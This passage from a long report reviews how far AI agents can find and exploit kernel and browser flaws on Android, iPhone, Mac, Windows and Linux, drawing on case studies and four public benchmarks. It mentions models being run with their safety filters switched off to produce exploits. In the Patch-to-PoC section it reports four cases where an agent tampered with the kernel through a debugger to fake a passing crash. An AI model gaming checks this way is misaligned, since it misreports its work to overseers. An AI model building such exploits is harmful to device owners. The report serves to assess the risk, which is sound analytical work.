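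The agent also had root access on its practice machine, though not in the final test. A real attacker could have the same access, because Cuttlefish and the kernel's source code are publicly available. The attacker would still need the victim to install the app, or another flaw to get a foothold.

A more serious gap is that the first filter admitted only code from Google's generic kernel. It excluded the drivers that chip and phone makers add, even though both the flaw in the Samsung television and Project Zero's easy Pixel flaw were in drivers. The source code for such drivers is not always available, but that may not protect them for long. *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security company Xint found a flaw in a Pixel driver in three hours without source code. The flaw lets any app switch the phone off but does not give the app root access. Xint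 files the post under "AI for Security", but it is unclear from that label how much of the work AI did.

The results are also limited by the use of one AI model and one brand of phone. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and other models might have done better or worse on the same flaws. A flaw in the generic kernel should in principle affect a Samsung or Xiaomi phone as well as a Pixel. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) explains why moving an exploit between brands is much harder than this suggests. The exploit has to account for different kernel versions, each manufacturer's own changes and defences, and differences between phone models, such as the amount of memory.

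Shehada and Qian's agent adapted to different kernel versions with little extra work, but it was not tested against Samsung's additional kernel protections. An exploit can work across brands. Maar points to IonStack, an attack that used one flaw in generic code to gain root on phones from several manufacturers. His own attacks used flaws in code written by the phone makers, which he considers more reliable to exploit. An agent that worked only from public Linux fixes would miss those flaws.

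### Google's response and attacks outside the laboratory

Google does not appear to have responded publicly to the experiment, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. In a related step, the company has cut the release cycle of its Chrome browser from four weeks to two, partly to deliver security fixes sooner, according to Kumari in *Why your devices may get more security updates*. But a browser update does not change the phone's kernel.

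Google's threat analysts have seen criminals try the same general approach on websites. Help Net Security reports that the analysts found an exposed server on which several AI agents worked together. The agents compared popular web applications before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims. The analysts said they had not seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation without a person involved before.

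This makes it more plausible that attackers, and not only academics, would try something like the Android experiment. However, web applications are much easier targets than a phone's kernel, and the analysts say attackers' current tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. Their report covers websites, so it is not evidence that anyone has used an agent-built kernel exploit against phone owners.

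### Have agents broken into other phones?

The clearest report on another Android brand is about Samsung's Galaxy S26 and S26+. The security company Dark Navy says it built a root exploit for the versions with Samsung's Exynos 2600 chip using AI, over several rounds of ordinary conversation. 24.KG's *Samsung Galaxy S26 и S26+ взломали с помощью искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a report by Android Authority, adds that the attack starts from an ordinary app. Dark Navy's demonstration showed Magisk, a popular tool for managing root access, running on the phones.

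Owners might welcome this exploit because Samsung has removed the official option to unlock its recent phones. Dark Navy calls its method the first of its kind since then. People use root access to remove preinstalled apps or change how the phone performs, although some banking apps then won't run. The same exploit would be just as useful in a malicious app.

Dark Navy's result suggests that AI-assisted attacks can work beyond the Pixel, but it resembles the television experiment more than Shehada and Qian's. "Several rounds" of conversation could mean a few general requests or detailed expert guidance. Without a count of failed attempts or a test by outsiders, it is impossible to say how much the AI contributed or how easily it could repeat the result.

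#### iPhones

Attacks on iPhones have also advanced, but AI's role in them is less clear. In October 2026, Calif demonstrated an iPhone 18 Pro jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions and gives the user root access. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, the attack bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple's version of hardware memory tagging, and survived a restart. A week later, Calif did the same to Apple's new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. Calif demonstrated attacks through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage, so its exploit chains involved more than privilege escalation.

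Calif had used Mythos Preview on the Mac, but there is no evidence that an agent also built its iPhone jailbreak. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) consists of demonstration videos and a promise to release everything "in due time", and it doesn't explain how the team found the flaws. Apple fixed most of them in an update on October 26. The notes for that update credit Anthropic with three fixes and OpenAI with four, out of 163 vulnerabilities, but those credits are for separate discoveries and don't show who or what built the jailbreak.

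Mediasat's *OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find about 35 flaws in Apple devices* (November 2026) relays a Forbes report that OpenAI and Calif used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find about 35 flaws across Apple's products. Some of the flaws could in theory let a malicious website take over an iPhone or a Mac. Calif says Apple fixed many of the flaws as soon as it learned about them.

The researchers also used the model to build an exploit against Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts an iPhone's functions to protect people who might face targeted attacks. Mediasat describes the exploit as removing the protection, while Infobae's *Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes it as bypassing certain protections. Infobae's narrower account fits better with the advice of Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, who still recommends Lockdown Mode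 because it blocks many other attacks.

Finding 35 flaws is impressive, but turning a flaw into a working exploit that gains root access takes much more work, as the 21 failed runs on Android showed. Duong says GPT-6 Cyber lets researchers write exploits much faster than earlier models did. Neither company appears to have published how many of the 35 flaws led to a working exploit, how many attempts failed, or how much Calif's specialists did themselves.

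## What have agents done on Macs, Windows PCs and desktop Linux?

The agent in Shehada and Qian's Android experiment exploited flaws that other people had already found and fixed. On computers, AI has sometimes helped to find a flaw, sometimes exploited a known one, and sometimes done both.

| Case | Who found the flaws? | Who exploited them? |
|---|---|---|
| M5 Mac | Calif's researchers with Mythos Preview | Calif's researchers with Mythos Preview |
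| 21 Windows kernel flaws | Already known and fixed | Mythos Preview, in eight cases |
| Mythos Preview's Linux chains | Not clear from Anthropic's count | Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic |
| Copy Fail (Linux) | A researcher with an AI tool | AI's role unclear |
| Dirty Frag and Fragnesia (Linux) | AI's role unclear | AI's role unclear |

An agent that can exploit known flaws threatens only people who haven't installed the latest updates. If it can also find new flaws, everyone who uses the product is at risk.

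### The M5 Mac exploit

In May 2026, Calif announced an exploit that lets an ordinary user account on a Mac open a command line as root. Calif ran it on a physical Mac with Apple's M5 chip, macOS 26.4.1 and Memory Integrity Enforcement switched on. As far as the company knows, this was the first public macOS kernel exploit on a machine with this defence.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* calls the defence the most significant upgrade to memory safety in the history of consumer operating systems. According to Calif, Apple's research found that the defence disrupted every public exploit chain against modern iPhones, including two recently leaked attack kits. But the attackers had built those chains before the defence existed, so the research couldn't show how well it would resist an attack designed to get past it.

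#### What memory tagging stops

Memory tagging works best against the two most common kinds of memory error. If the kernel writes past the end of a block of memory, the processor normally stops the write because the next block's tag doesn't match the pointer's. When the kernel releases a block, it can also give that memory a new tag so that leftover pointers to it stop working. Both errors then cause a crash instead of giving the attacker an exploit primitive.

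9to5Mac quotes Apple describing Arm's original specification as a tool for finding memory bugs. Apple's version is always on, so it protects devices during normal use as well as helping developers test software.

However, the processor can't use the tags to check whether a value is correct. If an attacker can get the kernel to write a wrong value through one of its own valid pointers, the tags match and the write goes ahead.

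Calif's exploit changes only data, but memory tagging can still catch that kind of attack, because a write past the end of a block would have the wrong tag whatever it changed. To avoid this, the attacker also needs flaws that make the kernel's access to memory look legitimate.

*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) describes the two flaws that Calif used. Both were in code that lets a Mac use files stored on another computer. One flaw returned memory that the kernel had never filled, so a program could read whatever data was left there. The other made the kernel treat one kind of data as another. Together, they could let an attacker read and write kernel memory. Neither flaw starts with a write past the end of a block or the use of released memory, which probably helped the attack survive memory tagging.

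#### What the experts added

Bruce Dang of Calif found the flaws on 25 April. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

Calif says Mythos Preview helped identify the flaws and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. The model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types. But Memory Integrity Enforcement was new, and Calif says bypassing it without human help "can be tricky", so the team contributed its expertise there.

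Calif's announcement doesn't support Cult of Mac's report that the bypass wasn't possible without human intervention, because Calif doesn't describe any attempt to let the model work alone. The company wanted to see what experts and a leading model could do together. It doesn't say which ideas came from the model, or how long the same three people would have needed without it.

Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) names Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" among the finders of the flaw that confused two kinds of data, but it names only Dang for the memory leak. Dang shares credit with Claude for a different flaw in the same list, so he may have found the leak without Claude, or he may just have filled in the two reports differently. The credits are too brief to show how the work was divided.

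#### How much have outsiders confirmed?

Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6 on 27 July 2026, more than two months after Calif's announcement. macOS 26.5, an earlier update, fixed a kernel flaw that Calif had reported, but that flaw was not part of the M5 exploit, according to the security website ironPeak.

The fixes confirm that the two flaws were real. Five other named people received credit for reporting the one that confused two kinds of data, so finding it did not require Calif's combination of experts and Mythos Preview. The credits don't show whether any of them used AI or could have turned the flaw into an exploit.

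Apple says that one of the flaws could let an app crash the system and that the other could let an app read kernel memory. These descriptions don't confirm that the flaws led to root, but they don't contradict Calif either, because Apple describes each flaw separately and Calif's exploit combined them. Apple's wording can also make a flaw sound less serious than it is. Apple described the flaw fixed in macOS 26.5 as a crash bug, but ironPeak argues that it was much more than that.

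The evidence for the complete attack therefore comes mainly from Calif, which published a video of it. The company scheduled a talk for 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, and promised to publish a full technical report afterwards. On 13 November, its website listed ten write-ups about Apple products, but still not the full report (Calif, 2026).

#### An attempt to rebuild the exploit

When Apple released its fix, Calif published the two flaws and challenged people, AI systems and mixed teams to turn them into a root exploit. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The agent knew about the flaws from the start, so the attempt tested whether it could exploit them, not whether it could find them.

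After five days, including 43 hours of active work, the agent had not reached root. It had built a way to write to chosen places in kernel memory and a limited way to read from them. It had also worked out the kernel's position after nine separate restarts. But it couldn't reliably find the data it had placed in memory, because the leak mostly returned empty memory on the virtual Mac it was attacking. The agent spent two days on this problem and was slow to accept that a step might work only about once in 20 restarts.

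Suiche told the agent when to think harder and when it had reached a dead end, but he did not choose its techniques. He did give it a small technical hint when he told it to look at the crash logs.

The agent wrote the account itself and predicted that the remaining steps to root access would need no new insight. That prediction deserves some scepticism, because many of the failed Android runs had also gained some control over the kernel's memory before their budgets ran out, and the last part of an exploit can be the hardest.

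Calif had three specialists and used a real M5 Mac, while Kimi K3 had one person commenting on its progress and worked mostly on a virtual machine. Any of these differences might explain why only Calif reached root, so the results don't show that Kimi K3 is worse than Mythos Preview at this work.

### Turning Windows updates into exploits

Anthropic's n-day study is a better test of what a model can do without expert help. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 21 fixes for the Windows kernel and asked them to attack the version without the fix. Shehada and Qian had set a similar task on Android, but their agent could read the source code, which Microsoft doesn't publish for Windows.

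All 21 flaws allowed local privilege escalation. They dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so a model could not have remembered an existing exploit. For each flaw, the model received information that an attacker could get on the day of the update:

- the machine code before and after the fix, with the public list of function names;
- an approximate reconstruction of the vulnerable source code;
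- a comparison of the two versions, function by function;
- Microsoft's short public description of the flaw.

Making the reconstructions and comparisons with standard tools took the researchers about two hours for the whole set. Each model then worked on a virtual machine as a user with limited privileges and no network access.

The researchers checked each result by rebuilding the model's program and running it on a fresh virtual machine. An attack counted as a full escalation only if it started with the limited account and ended as SYSTEM. A second model checked each attack for cheating and confirmed that it used the intended flaw.

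#### Eight escalations to SYSTEM

Each model had three attempts at each flaw. Anthropic's publicly available models ran with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might have had the same requests refused.

| Model | Flaws triggered, out of 21 | Full escalations to SYSTEM |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

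Mythos Preview caused its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. The eight escalations cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. Shehada and Qian's agent cost about $1,700 per exploit on Android, including failures and choosing which flaws to attack. Both results suggest model fees for such an exploit are in the low thousands of dollars, at least when the flaw is already public.

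Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but never reached SYSTEM. It came close in several attempts, where it had located the kernel and could read and write kernel memory, but it could not combine these abilities into a complete attack. Comparing the models only by number of crashes would miss most of the difference between them.

The Windows result, 18 crashes from 21 flaws, is not directly comparable with the Android result, where the agent triggered 38 of 152. Microsoft had already classified every Windows flaw as a way to gain higher rights, while Shehada and Qian started with a much broader collection for Android, including many flaws that an app could not reach. The Windows researchers had also set their test machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which made triggering easier to recognise. Once they had triggered a flaw, the two agents did about equally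 well, producing full exploits for 44% of the triggered flaws on Windows and 45% on Android.

Microsoft's predictions were a poor guide to which flaws the model could trigger. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those and reached SYSTEM through one of the flaws rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues argue that Microsoft bases its ratings on human researchers and might need to change them. However, a crash does not prove that Microsoft misjudged how hard a flaw is to exploit, so the support for their argument is thin, with only one escalation behind it.

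#### Could anyone do this in an afternoon?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month of updates into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without specialist knowledge. The costs support part of this claim, but the evidence for the rest is weaker.

Anthropic's specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the harness, and no beginner took part. A beginner might copy the harness or ask a model to build one, but the study didn't test this. The researchers timed each flaw separately and counted the first success in three attempts, so the short times depend on working on all the flaws at once. Only eight of the 21 flaws led to working exploits, so most of the month's updates would not have produced one.

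Xiao and colleagues point to earlier attacks to show how much faster the work has become. WannaCry, a program that spread across Windows computers in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released a fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. These comparisons probably exaggerate the change somewhat, because attackers may wait weeks for reasons unrelated to writing the exploit, while Anthropic's figures cover only the writing.

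Even so, a much slower agent could build an exploit before an organisation has updated all its computers. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a fleet, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. An exploit that takes two days to build would be ready well before then. The attacker would still need a foothold on each computer and a way to avoid detection.

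The virtual machine ran Windows Server 2025, a server system that shares much of its kernel code with the Windows versions on home PCs. Many of the flaws would probably affect home PCs too, but the researchers did not test the exploits there. Anthropic ran and graded the whole test, and no outside team appears to have repeated it.

#### Getting the foothold

The same study included flaws in the Firefox browser, which could give an attacker the necessary foothold. Mythos Preview worked from 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and produced 14 crashes and eight exploits that ran arbitrary code. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

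The researchers attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program, without the full browser's other defences, and never combined a Firefox exploit with a Windows one. The Firefox and Windows results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a PC through a web page.

The Firefox test, unlike the Windows test, measured how consistently models could trigger a flaw. The researchers gave three models 50 attempts at each of the 18 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered only one every time. These figures count crashes, not complete exploits, so they don't show how often Mythos Preview would gain SYSTEM privileges in 50 attempts at the same Windows flaw.

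### Exploit chains on Linux

Anthropic has also claimed that Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen working exploit chains on Linux, each from two to four vulnerabilities. An agent that can combine vulnerabilities can exploit ones that look fairly harmless on their own. Opus 4.8 failed at this step on Windows, where it had several useful abilities but could not combine them.

The Windows results make the claim plausible, but it comes from the company that developed the model, and a count of successes doesn't show how often the model failed. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, calls the approach to Mythos Preview "somewhat veiled". Antiy considers Copy Fail, another Linux case, more useful to study because its finders were more open about how they worked.

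#### Copy Fail

Copy Fail is a privilege-escalation flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and the flaw let a program change some of these copies without permission to change the files. An ordinary user could exploit this to become root.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, reported the flaw to the Linux developers on 23 March 2026. He had used Xint Code, a tool from Theori's Xint platform that uses AI to search source code for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* credits Lee with the discovery, while CyberScoop credits Theori's AI platform.

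Xint calls the discovery "AI-assisted" and says Lee's own research had led him to suspect that one way the kernel's encryption code handled file data might be a neglected source of flaws. The tool then searched all of that code for such flaws in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious one it found.

Lee told the tool where to look and what kind of mistake to look for, which is more guidance than Codex got from Calif's team, who suggested the television's device drivers. The hour also doesn't include the research that led to Lee's idea. Still, people had missed this flaw for nine years, and researchers could get much more out of each good idea with a tool that can check a suspicion across a large body of code in an hour.

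Xint describes how AI helped find Copy Fail but doesn't say whether AI also wrote the exploit. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help find a serious flaw, but not that an agent can both find one and exploit it to gain root access.

Outsiders have confirmed Copy Fail more thoroughly than the other flaws. Borecraft (2026), a small technology website, reports that the security companies Sysdig and Sophos independently confirmed that the exploit worked reliably on major versions of Linux, and that on 1 May CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use. Xint held back the exploit for a month while the makers of Linux systems prepared fixes, then published it. Attackers could have used Xint's version, so the listing isn't evidence that they had agents of their own.

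The flaw also affected some Windows PCs, because Windows can run Linux inside it. According to Borecraft, Microsoft planned to deliver the fixed Linux kernel through Windows Update on 12 May, after the exploit was public. CyberScoop says major Linux systems had their fixes before Theori's announcement, so some Windows users waited longer than many Linux users.

Theori used AI to write material for a website about the flaw, which CyberScoop criticized as boastful and short of technical detail. AI-written publicity can make real and exaggerated emergencies look much the same, which makes it harder to decide how urgently to install a fix.

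#### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Dirty Frag became public in early May, before any fix was available. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* quotes Kim, who found the flaw, as saying that, like Copy Fail, it gave immediate root access on all major versions of Linux. Kim said that someone had broken the agreement to keep the flaw secret until developers could fix it. According to the same comment, Linux developers responded to the two flaws by proposing an emergency switch that administrators could use without waiting for a patch.

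Kim doesn't mention AI in the quoted remarks, although the timing made it easy to see Dirty Frag as another AI discovery. AI's role in Fragnesia, another Linux flaw, is also unclear. Both flaws may still matter to anyone who runs Linux, but we can't count them as successes for coding agents without evidence of how people found and exploited them.

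## What do the public benchmarks measure, and where do agents fail?

Cases such as Copy Fail and the M5 Mac exploit show that an attack was possible, but rarely come with a count of failed attempts. A benchmark gives every agent the same flaws under the same conditions and scores every attempt. Four public benchmarks from 2026 test agents on known flaws in kernels or everyday software. They differ mainly in how far an agent must get to score.

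*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires only a crash of the Linux kernel. KEX-bench (Jang and colleagues) requires one exploit primitive, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete attack. ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) tracks an agent's progress from the faulty line of code to full control, but in a browser engine.

| Benchmark | Published | What the agent must achieve | Best result in the paper |
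|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-to-PoC | February 2026 | A kernel crash | GPT-5.1 Codex Max: 56 of 100 |
| KEX-bench | September 2026 | One verified primitive | Opus 4.6: 15 of 45, or 31 with a proof of concept |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | Code running with forbidden rights | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | May 2026 | Up to 16 abilities, ending with code of the attacker's choice | Mythos Preview: the final ability on 18 of 41 |

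These scores don't form a single scale, because the flaws, the time limits and the help given to the agents all differ.

### Why a crash proves little

A crash confirms that a flaw is real but doesn't by itself give an attacker control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* similarly warns against conflating discovering a vulnerability with developing an exploit for it.

Test conditions can make a crash look more impressive than it is. Researchers often build the kernel with a checker that reports a memory error as soon as it happens, though the same error might have no visible effect on an ordinary phone. The report confirms the error but doesn't show whether an attacker could control what it damages.

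Jang and colleagues counted both crashes and verified primitives, so their results show how misleading crashes can be. These are the four combinations of agent and model that caused the most crashes on the 25 Linux tasks, without a proof of concept:

| Agent and model | Crashes or confirmed faults | Verified primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
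| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 when judged by crashes, but worse when judged by primitives. Neither difference is firm because each combination had only one run, but a benchmark that measured only crashes would have missed the second.

### Triggering a known flaw

For each Linux flaw, Pu and colleagues gave their agent the fix and a kernel from just before the fix. The agent could read the source code, run programs in a virtual machine and use a debugger, which pauses running software and shows what is in its memory. It had up to ten hours per flaw and no internet access. The team included Shehada and Qian, who later ran the Android experiment.

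The 100 flaws came from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for working attacks on Linux. Someone had already exploited each flaw, so none of the agent's failures occurred because a flaw was impossible to exploit.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex, at a lower reasoning setting, triggered 47. An attempt with Codex Max took 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average, including failed attempts. A second run with Codex Max triggered 52 flaws, and the two runs together triggered 63 different flaws. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none.

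The automatic check accepted any kernel crash, so an agent could have passed by triggering the wrong bug. To rule this out, the researchers read the records of all the stronger model's successes in the first run. They also found four cases where an agent had used the debugger to tamper with the kernel and fake a crash. They counted these as failures and added rules to catch the same tampering in other runs.

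#### Memory, hints and older tools

Many of these flaws have published exploits, which might have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 59% of the flaws fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed later. This difference could be due to chance, so memorisation probably explains little of the result.

The messages in which Linux developers explain each fix mattered more. When the researchers removed these messages, the number of triggered flaws fell from 56 to 39. Vaguer messages might therefore slow attackers down a little, but an agent could still trigger many of the flaws from the changed code alone. Vaguer messages would also make it harder for phone makers to see which fixes are urgent.

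Agents also compare well with earlier automatic tools. SyzDirect is a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of varied inputs, and it targets the code that a fix changed. Its developers reported that it triggered 42 of 100 kernel flaws and took nearly 12 hours per success on average. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 57 of 85 flaws from the same collection and took an average of 17 minutes per success. The comparison is slightly unfair to SyzDirect because the researchers who tested the agent dropped 15 flaws they could not set up, but that can't account for the difference in speed.

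### Producing one verified primitive

Each KEX-bench task names a known flaw and the primitive the agent must build from it. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the fix. In half of the tests, it also receives a working proof of concept, so it does not need to work out how to trigger the flaw.

Jang and colleagues don't rely on the agent's word that it has succeeded. Their verifiers inspect the kernel directly:

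- If the task is to find the kernel's position, the verifier compares the agent's answer with the true address.
- If the task is to redirect the processor, the verifier picks a random destination and looks for it in the kernel's own record of the fault.
- If the task is to read or overwrite working memory, the verifier plants blocks with random contents and checks whether the agent has reported or replaced them.
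- On Windows, a second virtual machine reads the first one's memory to see whether the chosen value has arrived.

The random values change between runs, so an agent can't copy an answer from an earlier run. The researchers tested the Linux verifiers on four genuine exploits and 104 fake or faulty submissions, three times each. Some fakes only printed a convincing message, and others only caused a crash. The verifiers classified all 324 runs correctly. The researchers did no comparable test of the Windows verifier.

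#### How much a proof of concept helps

The best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks without a proof of concept and 23 with one. On Windows, it solved one of 20 tasks without a proof of concept and eight with one. Across all 11 combinations, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 22.8% when the agents had a proof of concept.

Public proofs of concept therefore help an attacker even when they do no damage themselves, but more than three-quarters of the attempts still failed. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved no tasks without a proof of concept and only two Linux tasks with one.

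The benchmark can't show that Windows is safer than Linux, although its figures make Windows look much safer, because the two sets of tasks differed. Every Windows task but no Linux task required a write to an arbitrary address. The agents could also read the Linux source code, while on Windows they had to work from machine code. Even the newest of the four benchmarks did not include the strongest models. Jang and colleagues' best model was Opus 4.6, while in Anthropic's own Windows study, Mythos Preview gained SYSTEM privileges with eight of 21 flaws.

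#### The spread between runs

Most KEX-bench scores come from a single attempt at each task. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five more times, with a proof of concept each time.

| Platform | Tasks solved in each of five runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Windows | 5, 6, 5, 3 and 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

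A difference of two or three tasks between two models could therefore easily be chance. The last column shows that on Linux, the agent solved about twice as many tasks in five tries as in an average single try, so many of the failures were bad luck and an attacker could overcome them by trying again. On Windows, the agent mostly solved the same few tasks each time, and it failed 13 tasks on all five tries. An attacker would probably need a better model or harness to solve those 13.

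The harness can matter as much as the model. Given a proof of concept, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks through Claude Code but only ten through OpenCode, another coding agent, with the same instructions, tools and limits. On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made about twice as many tool calls as Claude Code and ran more than three times as many test programs, but it submitted an answer to the final check on only five. On Windows, the two agents performed about equally.

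### Completing an attack

ExploitGym is much larger and requires a complete attack. Its 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and must run code with rights it should not have, which it proves by retrieving a secret. In the kernel tasks, even an account that appears to be root inside its restricted environment can't read the secret, so the agent has to exploit the kernel itself.

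A judging model then checks that the agent used the intended flaw, a safeguard that Shehada and Qian later copied. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 58 successful attempts. One judging model agreed with them on all 58, and the other on 56.

Each agent had two hours per task, with the main mitigations off. Wang and colleagues then switched the mitigations on and repeated the tasks that each agent had solved. These are the results for the two best models:

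| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

No other model did nearly as well. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks with mitigations off, and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Neither solved more than one kernel task.

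Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 overall, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel tasks, which are the relevant ones for privilege escalation. GPT-5.5 solved 11% of them and Mythos Preview solved 6%. With mitigations on, GPT-5.5 solved about 4% and Mythos Preview less than 2%. The overall ranking is therefore the wrong one to use when judging which model is the greater threat to a phone or television.

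Mitigations stopped 14 of GPT-5.5's 22 kernel exploits. In the kernel tests, however, turning mitigations on adds only two defences: KASLR and a restriction on how much of the kernel an ordinary program can reach. An Android phone also has SELinux, a stricter app sandbox and often further protections from the manufacturer. The results don't show how many of the remaining eight exploits would work against all of these.

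#### Reasons to think the scores are too low

Two hours is a short time for this work. When given six hours per task by Anthropic, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks throughout, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour. In the Android experiment, the median successful exploit took over 14 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached root with 17 of the 38 flaws it had triggered. The flaws and models were different, but the extra time probably explains some of the gap.

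Some of the 898 tasks may also be impossible. Nobody has written an exploit for every flaw in the collection, and many of the flaws came from fuzzers, which find harmless crashes as well as dangerous ones. A score of 157 out of 898 may therefore be more than 17% of what a perfect attacker could achieve. Across all the experiments, including the longer runs, agents solved 239 tasks.

Agents also retrieved the secret through flaws other than the intended one, which did not count as success. Mythos Preview retrieved it in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 in 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent found a more useful bug near the one it was studying. In a few cases it abandoned the given flaw as useless and searched the rest of the program. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the totals of 226 and 210 may be closer to the practical danger.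 They are weaker evidence that agents can discover flaws, because the programs are old versions whose other flaws may have been described in the models' training data.

#### Who ran the tests

The academic researchers designed ExploitGym, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among its authors, and Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that every model had identical prompts. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview alone had an additional file of instructions, which may have helped it a little in the comparison with GPT-5.5.

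The companies also switched off their safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's standard filters, when turned back on, blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. ExploitGym therefore measures what the models can do without these safeguards rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and each refusal counts as a failure.

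### The browser ladder and newer models

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, with all the engine's usual defences on. Lee and Brumley group the 16 abilities it tests into five tiers, in order: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, building primitives that work inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area of memory for a web page's data), building primitives that work outside the sandbox, and taking control of the program.

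The ladder shows how far each model got. Models publicly available at the time routinely reached the faulty code and often caused crashes, but almost none escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw. Mythos Preview went further and ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 21 when Cheng and colleagues also counted trials in which the harness prompted the model to keep going.

For one flaw, the known human exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complicated. This is good evidence that the model was not just repeating a published attack.

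*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports an ExploitBench score of 100%. If this self-reported figure is right, ExploitBench is already too easy to separate the strongest models, four months after its publication. A high score is still weak evidence that a model can exploit phones and televisions, because skill with a browser engine may not carry over to kernels. GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview on V8 but ahead of it on Linux.

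### Where the agents get stuck

#### Misunderstanding the flaw

An agent can fail because it misunderstands the flaw. Pu and colleagues studied 13 flaws that their agent never triggered and for which a person had published a full explanation. In eight cases the agent had misunderstood the cause or understood only part of it. Three failures came from the test setup, and two from timing.

In one of the eight, the fix and the developer's message both mentioned one kind of kernel record. The agent concluded that the flaw damaged this record and spent its effort trying to prove it, but the flaw damaged a related record that neither the fix nor the message mentioned. A person might make the same mistake at first, but the agent stuck with its theory even though the expected damage never appeared.

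Better tools didn't solve this problem. The agent generally used the debugger to confirm what it already believed, and it triggered only one fewer flaw without it. Reaching the faulty code wasn't the main obstacle either. In all 29 failed attempts where the agent set the debugger to stop at a chosen point in the kernel, the kernel stopped there at least once.

#### From a crash to a primitive

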